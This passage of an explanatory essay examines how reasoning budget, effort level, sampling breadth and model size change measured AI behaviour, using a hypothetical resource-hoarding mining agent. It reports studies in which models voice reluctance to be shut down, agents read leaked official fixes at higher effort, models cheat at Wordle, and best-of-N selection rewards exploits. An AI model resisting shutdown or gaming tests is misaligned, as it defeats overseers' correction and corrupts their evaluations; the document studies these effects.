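In the controlled setup, the researchers prompted Claude and the open-weight models with a budget of up to 16,384 tokens, a phrase such as "think harder" and an instruction to use the whole budget. For the OpenAI models, they used the built-in low, medium and high levels. They ran every question three times at each budget. Realized reasoning length rose with the budget, though not in proportion. The researchers grouped runs by assigned budget and plotted each group at its mean realized length, which keeps the comparison fair and shows how much reasoning the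 models did.

In the natural setup, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and averaged accuracy at each rank across all questions. Every rank contains the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't produce a trend.

One group of tasks contained trivial questions surrounded by distractions. In an example from Gema and colleagues, someone has an apple and an orange, and a friend says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The model has to say how many fruits there are. With math distractors like this, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly every question correctly when it used little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% when it reasoned at greater length. It often reached the simple answer in its reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant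 numbers.

Another task required predicting students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with the real grades. As its reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included examples of other students with their grades, this decline disappeared for almost all models. In both tasks, longer reasoning gave weak considerations more influence. The same could happen when an agent reasons about whether it needs spare ore.

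The two setups often gave opposite results on zebra puzzles, which are logic puzzles that require tracking many clues. Some models' results also differed between setups on the counting questions.

| Task and model | With larger assigned budgets | In naturally longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with math distractors, Claude Opus 4 | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Counting with math distractors, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | rises, then levels off | falls |
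| Counting with math distractors, DeepSeek R1 | no clear trend | falls, from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Zebra puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini | rises | falls |

On the zebra puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their naturally longer runs. Gema and colleagues suggest that explicit budgets may keep models from exploring aimlessly. A simpler explanation is that trouble with a puzzle causes both the long run and the wrong answer. The longest runs often contained repeated attempts to resolve contradictions, and a model that makes a bad deduction early will run into contradictions later. The data don't settle which explanation is right, but they show that natural variation in length can't replace an experiment that sets budgets. Hägele and colleagues found a similar reversal in how consistent models' errors are.

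The wording of the budget matters too. The accuracy of o3-mini on zebra puzzles rose with longer reasoning when it was instructed to use the full budget, but fell with longer reasoning when it was told it could use less. Two studies with the same nominal budgets could therefore reach opposite conclusions because of one sentence in the prompt.

The researchers also tried nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 mostly did as well or better. The main exception was a task in which models can wrongly complete a famous phrase instead of following instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with reasoning than without, but increasing the reasoning budget didn't lower its performance further. A failure that gets worse with model size doesn't necessarily get worse with more reasoning, so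 tests of one compute variable can't replace tests of the other.

### Answers about being turned off

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions on safety-related attitudes. One set has 953 questions about survival. In a typical question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which has to answer whether it is okay with that.

As reasoning increased in the controlled setup, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. o3's share rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71–72%. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any feelings about it. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described reluctance to stop but questioned whether the reluctance was real.

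The 13-point fall is reasonable evidence that the controlled setup changed what Claude Sonnet 4 said about itself, but weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. The no-reasoning condition used a different prompt that told the model not to think, so moving from it to the smallest budget changes both the instructions and the amount of reasoning. The phrases urging more thought could also invite introspection. Comparing budgets of 1,024 and 16,384 tokens avoids the first problem, and the researchers still found more emotional language at the larger budget.

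They also chose the survival questions for closer analysis because those showed a clear trend. Most of the 135 combinations of 15 question sets and nine models gave flat or noisy results. The questions on seeking power and wealth are closer to acquisitiveness, and neither set showed a clear trend in any of the six Claude and OpenAI models. All of these results are stated preferences, and an agent that says it minds being unplugged may still do nothing to prevent it.

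### Effort levels in working agents

Sun and colleagues tested how effort level affects eight models on four benchmarks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, work in a computer terminal and repairs to real software projects. For each model and benchmark, they kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same and changed only the effort level.

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget the model can leave unspent. If effort were a ceiling, an easy task would cost about the same at every level, because the model would stop when it was done. But costs rose with effort even on tasks that a model solved at every level. Between low and "xhigh", the highest level tested on these models, the mean cost of a terminal task grew 2.5-fold for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and threefold for Claude Sonnet 5. The mean cost of a software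 repair grew about 4.5-fold for GPT-5.6-sol.

Multiplying every task's reasoning tokens by the same factor worsens the confound between compute and task difficulty. Tripling the reasoning adds 2,000 tokens to a 1,000-token task and 20,000 to a 10,000-token task. The hard tasks therefore receive most of the extra tokens, and they may already have the highest rates of bad behavior. Comparing each task with itself at another effort level avoids this problem.

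Agents also looked for existing answers more often at higher effort. The containers for the software tasks included each project's full history, which in many cases contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the agent still tried to look up an answer online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked those attempts.

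The leaked fixes also distorted the capability results. In the original environment, GPT-5.6-sol solved 61.4% of the software tasks at low effort and 77.3% at xhigh. In the corrected environment, it solved 59.1% at both levels. At least for this model and these tasks, most of the apparent benefit of higher effort seems to have come from finding the leaked fixes, whether or not that counts as specification gaming.

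Higher effort probably changed what the agent tried at each step, rather than only giving it more chances to find the fix. On software tasks that it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6-sol made an average of 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. If each call had the same chance of reading the fix, that increase would raise the share of tasks on which the agent read it from 15.9% to about 28%. This estimate is crude, since call counts may differ on the other tasks, but it is far below the 75% observed at xhigh.

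The software benchmark had only 44 tasks, and Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task once per effort level to save money. The shares of 15.9% and 75.0% correspond to 7 and 33 tasks, a gap far too large to be chance. Results for individual tasks are less reliable. On the terminal benchmark, GPT-5.6-sol lost eight tasks and gained five when effort went from high to xhigh, which could easily happen between two runs at the same level.

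The researchers repeated part of the analysis with data from another software benchmark, which had four runs per task and covered five of their models. Costs again rose with each increase in effort. As before, some tasks solved at lower effort failed at higher effort, but about as often as expected by chance. This check didn't cover the reading of leaked fixes, so that result is still based on single runs.

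### Tokens per call and tokens per episode

An agent usually calls its model many times in one episode, so a limit on reasoning tokens per call doesn't limit the total. The agent can also take more actions when it reasons less before each one. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the episodes without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much as those at low effort.

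The condition with reasoning off uses zero reasoning tokens, so it falls to the left of low effort on a reasoning-token axis, but it falls well to the right on a total-cost axis. If GPT-5.6-luna took more resources with reasoning off, the token chart would suggest that reasoning makes it more restrained, while the cost chart would suggest that spending more makes it greedier.

Much of the cost comes from rereading. At each call the model receives the whole history of the episode so far. If the initial prompt has p tokens and each call adds t tokens, the total input over n calls is

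input = n · p + t · n(n − 1) / 2

With p = 2,000 and t = 1,000, an episode of 15 calls uses 135,000 input tokens and one of 30 calls uses 495,000, so doubling the calls nearly quadruples the input. The software tasks fit this pattern. GPT-5.6-sol made roughly twice as many calls at xhigh effort as at low effort, and its input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task. A study that reports only reasoning tokens leaves out this part of the computation.

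Longer episodes also give the agent more chances to misbehave. If a study counts an episode as acquisitive when the agent over-collects even once, the rate will tend to rise with the number of moves. Roth and colleagues let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games, and the models often cheated for the first time only after several games. Once a model had cheated, it nearly always cheated again, so a single early discovery can affect its behavior for the rest of a long episode. This correlation doesn't show that cheating once makes a model more willing to cheat, because the model may just have learned where the solution file was.

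### Longer histories

A longer history can change behavior even when the assigned budget stays the same. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four repeated games in which each player gains in the short run by betraying the others. The games lasted up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

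In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two past rounds visible, but only 20.6% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. Most models cooperated little with no visible history.

The decline depended on what the history contained. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the visible history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. A study that lengthens an agent's history therefore also has to report what the added history contains.

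Raising effort can set off the same process indirectly. At higher effort, the mining agent may check its work more often and make 30 calls instead of 15. By the later calls, its history may show the rival taking ore several times, and the agent may start hoarding in response. In that case, the assigned budget caused the hoarding by giving the agent a longer record of the rival's behavior, not by making it think more carefully about any one move.

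To isolate the effect of deliberation, an experimenter can save the transcript just before a decision and rerun only that decision at several assigned budgets. The result may depend on which transcript is saved. When Liu and colleagues had models answer without written reasoning, long histories often reduced cooperation less. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 visible rounds cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. This gap isn't typical, because the researchers selected the game with the largest gap for each model. But it suggests that more reasoning could have little effect after a peaceful history and a large effect after a history of betrayals.

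## Sampling breadth

Unlike longer reasoning, drawing more samples can't change what a model decides. If the mining agent over-collects in 1% of single attempts, each of 100 independent attempts still has a 1% chance of over-collecting. Any trend in behavior as sampling breadth grows must therefore come from the selection rule or from how the researcher counts the samples.

This holds only if all the samples come from the same prompt and settings. Language models have a temperature setting similar to the one in tree search. At temperature zero, a model nearly always repeats the same output, so breadth experiments use a higher value. If the single-sample baseline runs at zero, the agent takes its most likely action and never over-collects. Going from one sample to many then also changes the temperature. A harness that shows the model its earlier attempts also changes the probabilities, because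 later attempts start from a different prompt.

### One act under four rules

Suppose the agent drafts several plans for one decision, and each has a 1% chance of being acquisitive, meaning that it takes more than ten units of ore. A researcher can report the average rate across the drafts or the chance that at least one draft is acquisitive. Or the harness can choose between acquisitive and restrained plans by majority vote, or use the plan a grader rates highest.

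| Rule | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least one acquisitive plan | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Majority vote | 1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Grader's favorite, acquisitive plans score highest | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| Grader's favorite, acquisitive plans score lowest | 1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

An agent that selects from several sampled plans can choose an acquisitive one only if at least one sample is acquisitive, and it must choose one if they all are. If N independent samples are each acquisitive with probability p, the rate of acquisitive choices therefore lies between p^N and 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 1%, both limits are 1% for one sample, but they are almost 0% and 63% for 100 samples. More samples widen the range of possible rates, and the selection rule determines where in that range the agent falls.

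Most graders fall between the two extremes in the table, and their curves can change direction. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for how often the highest-scoring sample is of a particular kind. If 1% of an agent's plans are acquisitive, 94% score below those and 5% score above them, the highest-scoring of N plans is acquisitive with probability 0.95^N − 0.94^N. This probability rises from 1% with one sample to about 7% with 20, then falls to 0.4% with 100. A study that stops at 20 samples would therefore report that acquisitiveness grows with sampling, the opposite of what a study starting at 20 would report.

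Majority voting doesn't always favor restraint either. It amplifies whatever the model does more than half the time, so an agent that over-collects in 60% of single attempts will over-collect in about 98% of majority votes over 101 samples. The result also depends on which plans count as the same. Suppose 30% of plans take all fifty units and the other 70% are split evenly among seven smaller amounts. Restraint wins if plans are grouped as "acquisitive" or "restrained", but fifty wins if the vote is for the most common exact amount, because each smaller amount gets only 10%.

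### Coverage and smooth curves

For tasks with a correct answer, researchers call the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds *coverage*, or pass@k. If each sample succeeds with probability p, coverage on a single task is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula in the second row of the table. The formula also applies to unwanted acts. When p is 1%, coverage passes 50% at 69 samples.

Researchers don't need a new experiment for every k. They can generate N samples, count the c successes and compute the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them:

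coverage = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One acquisitive plan among 100 gives 10% at k = 10 and 100% at k = 100. That last figure rests on a single event, so the curve needs many more samples than the largest k on its axis.

The coverage curve averaged over tasks looks different from the curve for one task. In a test set with four equal parts, where p is 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, average coverage is 3% with one sample, 19% with 10, 43% with 100, 68% with 1,000 and 91% with 10,000. This is close to a straight line when the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic axis, although the curve for each part rises steeply and then levels off.

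In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law in the number of attempts, although it fell exponentially on each task. Their data covered 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests. They proved that the power law appears when the distribution of p, the single-attempt success rate, has enough very small values across tasks and follows a power law near zero. Llama 3 8B deviated from the law on the harmful requests because repeated attempts got past its refusals on every one, so it lacked the group of tasks with very small p.

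The slope of a smooth coverage curve therefore depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the agent. Adding scenarios in which over-collection is very rare would flatten the curve even if the model stayed the same. A histogram of p across scenarios is more informative, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that fitting this distribution forecasts the exponent more accurately than fitting the curve does.

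### Finding a good sample

The experiments that drew attention to repeated sampling are now mostly of historical interest. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are far behind today's. On a benchmark of software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems when given one attempt, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Sampling could therefore replace some training compute, at least where a program could check the answers.

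Without a checker, most of the benefit disappeared. On competition math, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 79.8% at 100 samples to 95.3% at 10,000, while accuracy with the usual selection methods rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%. Voting levels off because each answer's share of the votes stabilizes, so a correct answer that appears in 1% of samples keeps losing. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) later combined model-written tests with a model's own choice among ten candidate repairs, which recovered about half the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage.

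Automatic checkers make mistakes too, and more sampling doesn't remove them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry programming tasks until a solution passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked that solution with a much larger set of tests. Solutions that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. With a penalty for each wrong solution that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation carried no penalty.

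The same mechanism can make an agent look more prone to gaming its instructions even when the model's inclination to cheat hasn't changed. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of solving it honestly, a 1% chance of passing by exploiting a gap in the tests, and otherwise fails. With one attempt, the agent submits an exploit 1% of the time. If it can retry up to 100 times, it submits one nearly 17% of the time, because one in six passing solutions is an exploit. On a harder task, where the chance of an honest solution is only 0.1% and the chance of an exploit is still 1%, 91% of passing solutions are exploits.

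### Best-of-N as pressure on a proxy

*Best-of-N* sampling draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer. As N grows, the samples include better outputs, but also more outputs that score well because the reward model misjudges them.

Researchers often express this pressure as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and the model's original policy, the same measure that appeared in the penalty for tree search. For best-of-N it is at most

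log N − (N − 1) / N

in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. The bound is 1.4 nats at N = 10, 3.6 at 100 and 5.9 at 1,000. A divergence of 3.6 nats means that a typical selected output is about 37 times as likely under best-of-100 as in a single draw.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats for any N. The formula is accurate when samples rarely repeat, as with long texts, but even then it is a poor guide to how much selection changes a particular behavior. If we classify the mining agent's 100 plans only as acquisitive or restrained, selection shifts the distribution over those two categories by 2.3 nats when acquisitive plans score highest and by 0.01 nats when they score lowest.

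Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this pressure does to true quality. Human ratings were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of the human and labeled the data for smaller proxy models. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the divergence, the curves were

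best-of-N: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues had chosen the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it held up when they went to 60,000.

The best-of-N curve falls back to its starting level when the divergence is four times what it was at the peak. If the peak came at 100 samples, the gain would disappear at about 5 million samples, so a study that tests only a modest range of N could easily miss the decline.

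At the same divergence, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning gave different gold scores. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence both to improve the model and to over-optimize it. Gao and colleagues found that the methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, and they advise against using divergence to compare optimization methods. Matching a best-of-100 agent with a trained agent at 3.6 nats of divergence therefore wouldn't give a fair comparison of their behavior.

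In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The same law held for best-of-N and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing samples instead of updating the network's weights. This suggests that some of the difference Gao and colleagues saw comes from how training changes a network, though the later experiments didn't test that directly.

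The decline at large N also has a theoretical basis. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model can get worse once N passes a threshold, and they observed this on grade-school math problems. Their alternative method limits how far selection can favor unlikely outputs, and its performance doesn't degrade as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is still optimal when the goal is to beat the original model in pairwise comparisons, though too large an N leads to reward hacking. A decline at high N is therefore good evidence that the grader is flawed, but only weak evidence about the model that produced the samples.

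### Actions that can't be undone

An agent can sample plans and compare them before it acts, or it can complete several episodes and keep the best one. In the second case, every episode has already happened by the time one is chosen. If the mining agent runs ten episodes in a real mine and a grader keeps a restrained one, there is still a 9.6% chance that the agent over-collected in at least one. The behavior measure should count every episode that affects the world, including those the grader rejects.

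Selecting among completed episodes makes sense in a simulation or a sandbox that the experimenter can reset. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) uses this selection for robots only as an upper bound on performance, because a real robot generally can't return to the same state and try every candidate action.

Where resets are possible, the judge that chooses among attempts can matter more than the number of attempts. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 Mini attempt each desktop task ten times, then used a judge to choose one attempt. The success rate rose from 49.8% to 50.4% when the judge scored each attempt separately, and to 60.2% when it compared summaries of all ten.

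In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at each turn and a second model pick one to run. On terminal tasks this improved accuracy by 5–10%, and the agents took fewer turns, got stuck in loops less often and tested their work better.

For a study of behavior, this design changes several things at once. Going from one sample to four also added the judgment of a second, more capable model. The episodes were also shorter, which can lower a per-episode rate by itself. The selector has to predict an action's consequences from its description, so it may approve an irreversible step whose harm would have been obvious afterward.

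Choosing at every turn can also apply much more selection pressure for the same number of samples. With four candidates at each of 30 turns, the harness draws 120 samples, and the divergence bounds add up to 19 nats. A single choice among 120 complete plans has a bound of 3.8 nats. A chart with the number of samples on the horizontal axis would place both agents at 120.

### More samples or more copies

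The number of samples per decision is also easy to confuse with the number of deployed copies. One agent that drafts 100 plans carries out only one of them, while 100 copies that draft one plan each carry out all 100. If p, the chance that a plan over-collects, is 1%, a single agent that picks its plan by majority vote will almost never over-collect, but the 100 copies will together over-collect once on average.

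Deployment also exposes a model to more situations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat the number of queries as a separate scaling variable. They estimate how likely each test query is to trigger a behavior, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

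They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. This is encouraging for forecasting rare behavior, although the questions measured stated choices rather than actions.

Repeating one situation can't replace testing many. Suppose the mining agent over-collects on 1% of attempts in every town. A hundred attempts in one town then have a 63% chance of showing this at least once, and so does one attempt in each of a hundred towns. But if the agent always over-collects in 1% of towns and never in the others, one attempt in each of a hundred towns still has a 63% chance of showing it, while a hundred attempts in one random town have only a 1% chance.

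These figures also assume that the copies act independently. Copies with the same weights may react to the same trigger, such as a rumor of a shortage that spreads on one day in a hundred. If the rumor makes all 100 copies over-collect, the average is still one over-collecting copy per day, but all the cases fall on the same day.

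## Parameter count and training compute

Parameter count and training compute change the network itself, unlike simulations, reasoning tokens and samples. Parameter count and training compute usually rise together, because developers who build a larger model nearly always train it on more text, and both changes add to training compute.

For a standard language model, a good approximation of pretraining compute is

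C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the parameter count and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the best use of a fixed C is to grow N and D in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with ten times the parameters gets ten times the data and a hundred times the compute. A trend against any one of the three could then be due to either of the others.

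### Designs that separate size from data

Training compute depends on the product of model size and data, so an experiment that changes one of these three quantities must also change at least one of the others. The experimenter has to choose which one to hold fixed.

Suppose over-collection in the mining town falls by 4 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters at fixed data, and rises by 6 points with every tenfold increase in data at fixed parameters. Four reasonable study designs would then each give a different result.

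| Design | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Change in over-collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and data grow together | 1 → 10 billion | 20 → 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 → 1.2 × 10^22 | +2 points |
| Equal data | 1 → 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 → 1.2 × 10^22 | −4 points |
| Equal compute | 1 → 10 billion | 2,000 → 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | −10 points |
| Checkpoints of one run | 10 billion | 20 → 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 → 1.2 × 10^22 | +6 points |

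The design in the top row is the most common because developers build their released model families this way. In this example, over-collection rises with model size under that design, although increasing size alone reduces it.

An equal-data family comes closest to isolating size, since all the networks are trained on the same text. An equal-compute family suits someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget, but its smallest network is trained on ten times as much text as its largest, so a difference between them could come from size or training data. *Checkpoints*, the copies of a network that developers save during training, hold size fixed and require only one training run to produce the whole curve.

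Training programs usually make smaller and smaller weight adjustments toward the end of a run, which noticeably improves the network. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had this final stage, so it does worse than a network whose run was planned to end at that amount of data. The experimenter can correct for this by briefly continuing training from each checkpoint with shrinking adjustments.

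Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) combined two of the designs in *Pythia*. They trained networks of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, and released 154 checkpoints of each. A researcher can use such a grid to fit separate slopes for size and data. The Pythia networks are much too weak to serve as agents today, but the layout is still the right one for anyone who can afford it.

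Models compared at equal data also need to be trained on the same kind of text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned, and adding documents about well-behaved AI made them less so. If a larger model is trained on a newer web scrape, its data probably includes more text about misbehaving AI, and researchers could mistake the effect of that text for an effect of size.

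### Total parameters, active parameters and distillation

Parameter count is ambiguous for a *mixture-of-experts* model, which splits some of its layers into many subnetworks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The count can refer to *total* parameters, which are all the model's weights, or *active* parameters, which are the weights used to process a given token.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore 1.7 times as large as the Llama model by total parameters, but about one-eleventh as large by active parameters. Both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and N in the formula for C is the active count, so DeepSeek-V3's training compute was also roughly one-eleventh of the Llama model's. Total parameters are probably the better guide to how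 much a network can store, and active parameters to how much computation goes into each token. It's not obvious which of these matters more for a given behavior, so a study that includes mixture-of-experts models should try both.

*Distillation* causes a different problem, because a small student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher, which takes far less compute than learning the same things from raw text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. Meta later distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

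A distilled model is likely to pick up its teacher's habits as well as its skills. If a developer distills three small models from its largest and all four over-collect at about the same rate, the resulting flat curve may only show that the small models copied the large one. Excluding distilled models solves this problem when developers disclose which models are distilled.

*Post-training*, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, can also differ within a model family. A developer may put more effort into the flagship model, or use newer reward models for whichever size it finished last. Even when the procedure is the same, larger models use more compute, since the same number of reinforcement-learning steps takes about ten times the FLOP on a network with ten times the active parameters.

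Anthropic gave figures for four models that went through post-training in the same batch. In an automated alignment audit, where lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Scores fell as the pretrained network became larger and stronger. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was in a test, which could explain some of the improvement. The comparison also only ranks the pretrained networks, and size and pretraining quality rise together in that ranking.

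### Self-preservation and model size in 2022

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known early result on model size and stated goals, which points in the opposite direction. The study used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, then gave them to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and varying amounts of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences.

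Larger models more often gave answers expressing a desire to acquire resources and to keep their goals from being changed. They also more often repeated users' opinions back to them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. With more RLHF, models' answers expressed a stronger desire to avoid being shut down, one of the first cases in which more RLHF made a behavior worse.

The size effect was modest for self-preservation. Before any RLHF steps, most of the models gave the self-preserving answer about 50% of the time, and the two largest, with 22 and 52 billion parameters, gave it about 60%. A model that can't follow a two-option question also scores 50%, so some of the rise may have occurred because only the larger models understood the question well enough to answer consistently.

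Later tests weakened the general claim. OpenAI's purely pretrained models showed little or no sycophancy on the same questions, and it didn't increase with model size, although some of its fine-tuned models were sycophantic. The original study's models with zero RLHF steps may not have been purely pretrained. Anthropic's procedure at the time appears to have included an earlier step that trained models to act as if they had just read fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. If so, these models had already had some training in how to please a user, and the larger ones may simply have learned it better.

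Gema and colleagues took their survival questions from the same collection, and the trend again differed from model to model. Given this and the falling misalignment scores in Anthropic's latest models, there is now little reason to expect stated self-preservation to generally rise with model size. The 2022 results are better read as describing one family of models and its training.

### Why larger AlphaZero networks can play worse

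Larger networks can also make worse decisions, which a study could mistake for a change in goals. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on four board games. Playing strength rose with parameter count as a power law in Connect Four and Pentago, but in Checkers and Oware it rose up to a certain size and then fell.

Every agent used 300 simulations per move in training and testing, so a difference in search can't explain the fall. The Oware agents also hadn't reached the highest possible rating, because agents trained with different settings were rated higher.

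The explanation that Neumann and Gros propose starts from how often each position occurs. In all these games, frequency roughly follows *Zipf's law*:

frequency of the position ranked n ∝ 1 / n^α

The measured α is close to 1, so the hundredth most common position occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. Networks learn the common positions best, and larger networks can learn more of the rare ones.

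In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, so the number of possible positions grows very quickly and nearly all the common ones are openings. In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces until the board is almost empty. Games that played out very differently end in the same few positions, so those positions become common too. Beyond a certain frequency rank, more than 80% of the Oware positions come from late in the game.

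The larger Oware networks predicted the outcome of these late positions better than the smaller networks did, but predicted openings worse. The gain matters less than the loss, because even an unguided search can find the right move on a nearly empty board. In the largest network, the error on openings fell at first, then rose toward the end of training, as if the network had learned the openings and then forgotten them. Neumann and Gros suggest that the correct value of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, whereas a late position has a fixed outcome that is easy to retain.

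The forgetting is well documented in the Oware data, but its cause is still a hypothesis. Removing all the late turns from training doesn't eliminate the forgetting, and the pattern is harder to see in Checkers.

The mining town has the same structure as Oware if most episodes end with an empty mine. A larger network might become very good at estimating the value of states with an empty mine while misestimating the value of the early choices about spare ore. Over-collection would then rise with parameter count and look like a stronger preference for resources. Comparing the network's value estimates with actual outcomes, separately for early and late decisions, would reveal the error.

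Neumann and Gros also found that the scaling exponent for network size changed with the temperature at which trained Connect Four agents picked their moves, even at temperatures where the agents were just as likely to choose an optimal move. Temperature alters which positions come up, and networks of different sizes play different positions well. A behavior study that compares sizes should therefore use the same temperature for every size and preferably repeat the comparison at another temperature.

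### Pretraining FLOP and reinforcement-learning FLOP

Training compute is the total FLOP from stages that change a network in different ways. Pretraining teaches the network to continue text by both greedy and generous miners, without favoring either way of acting. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating episodes, and the feedback on a long episode may be a single number, but it applies directly to the agent's behavior.

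A simplified model shows why more reinforcement learning has no fixed direction. Let p be the share of episodes in which the agent over-collects, and suppose each training update reweights episodes exponentially according to their reward. After t updates,

log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = log(p_0 / (1 − p_0)) + η · t · Δ

where η is the strength of an update and Δ is the reward for over-collecting minus the reward for restraint. Start at p = 2% and let η · Δ be 0.1. The rate is 13% after 20 updates, 50% after 39 and 89% after 60. If the rewards are reversed, so that η · Δ is −0.1, the rate after 39 updates is 0.04%. The two runs use the same amount of compute.

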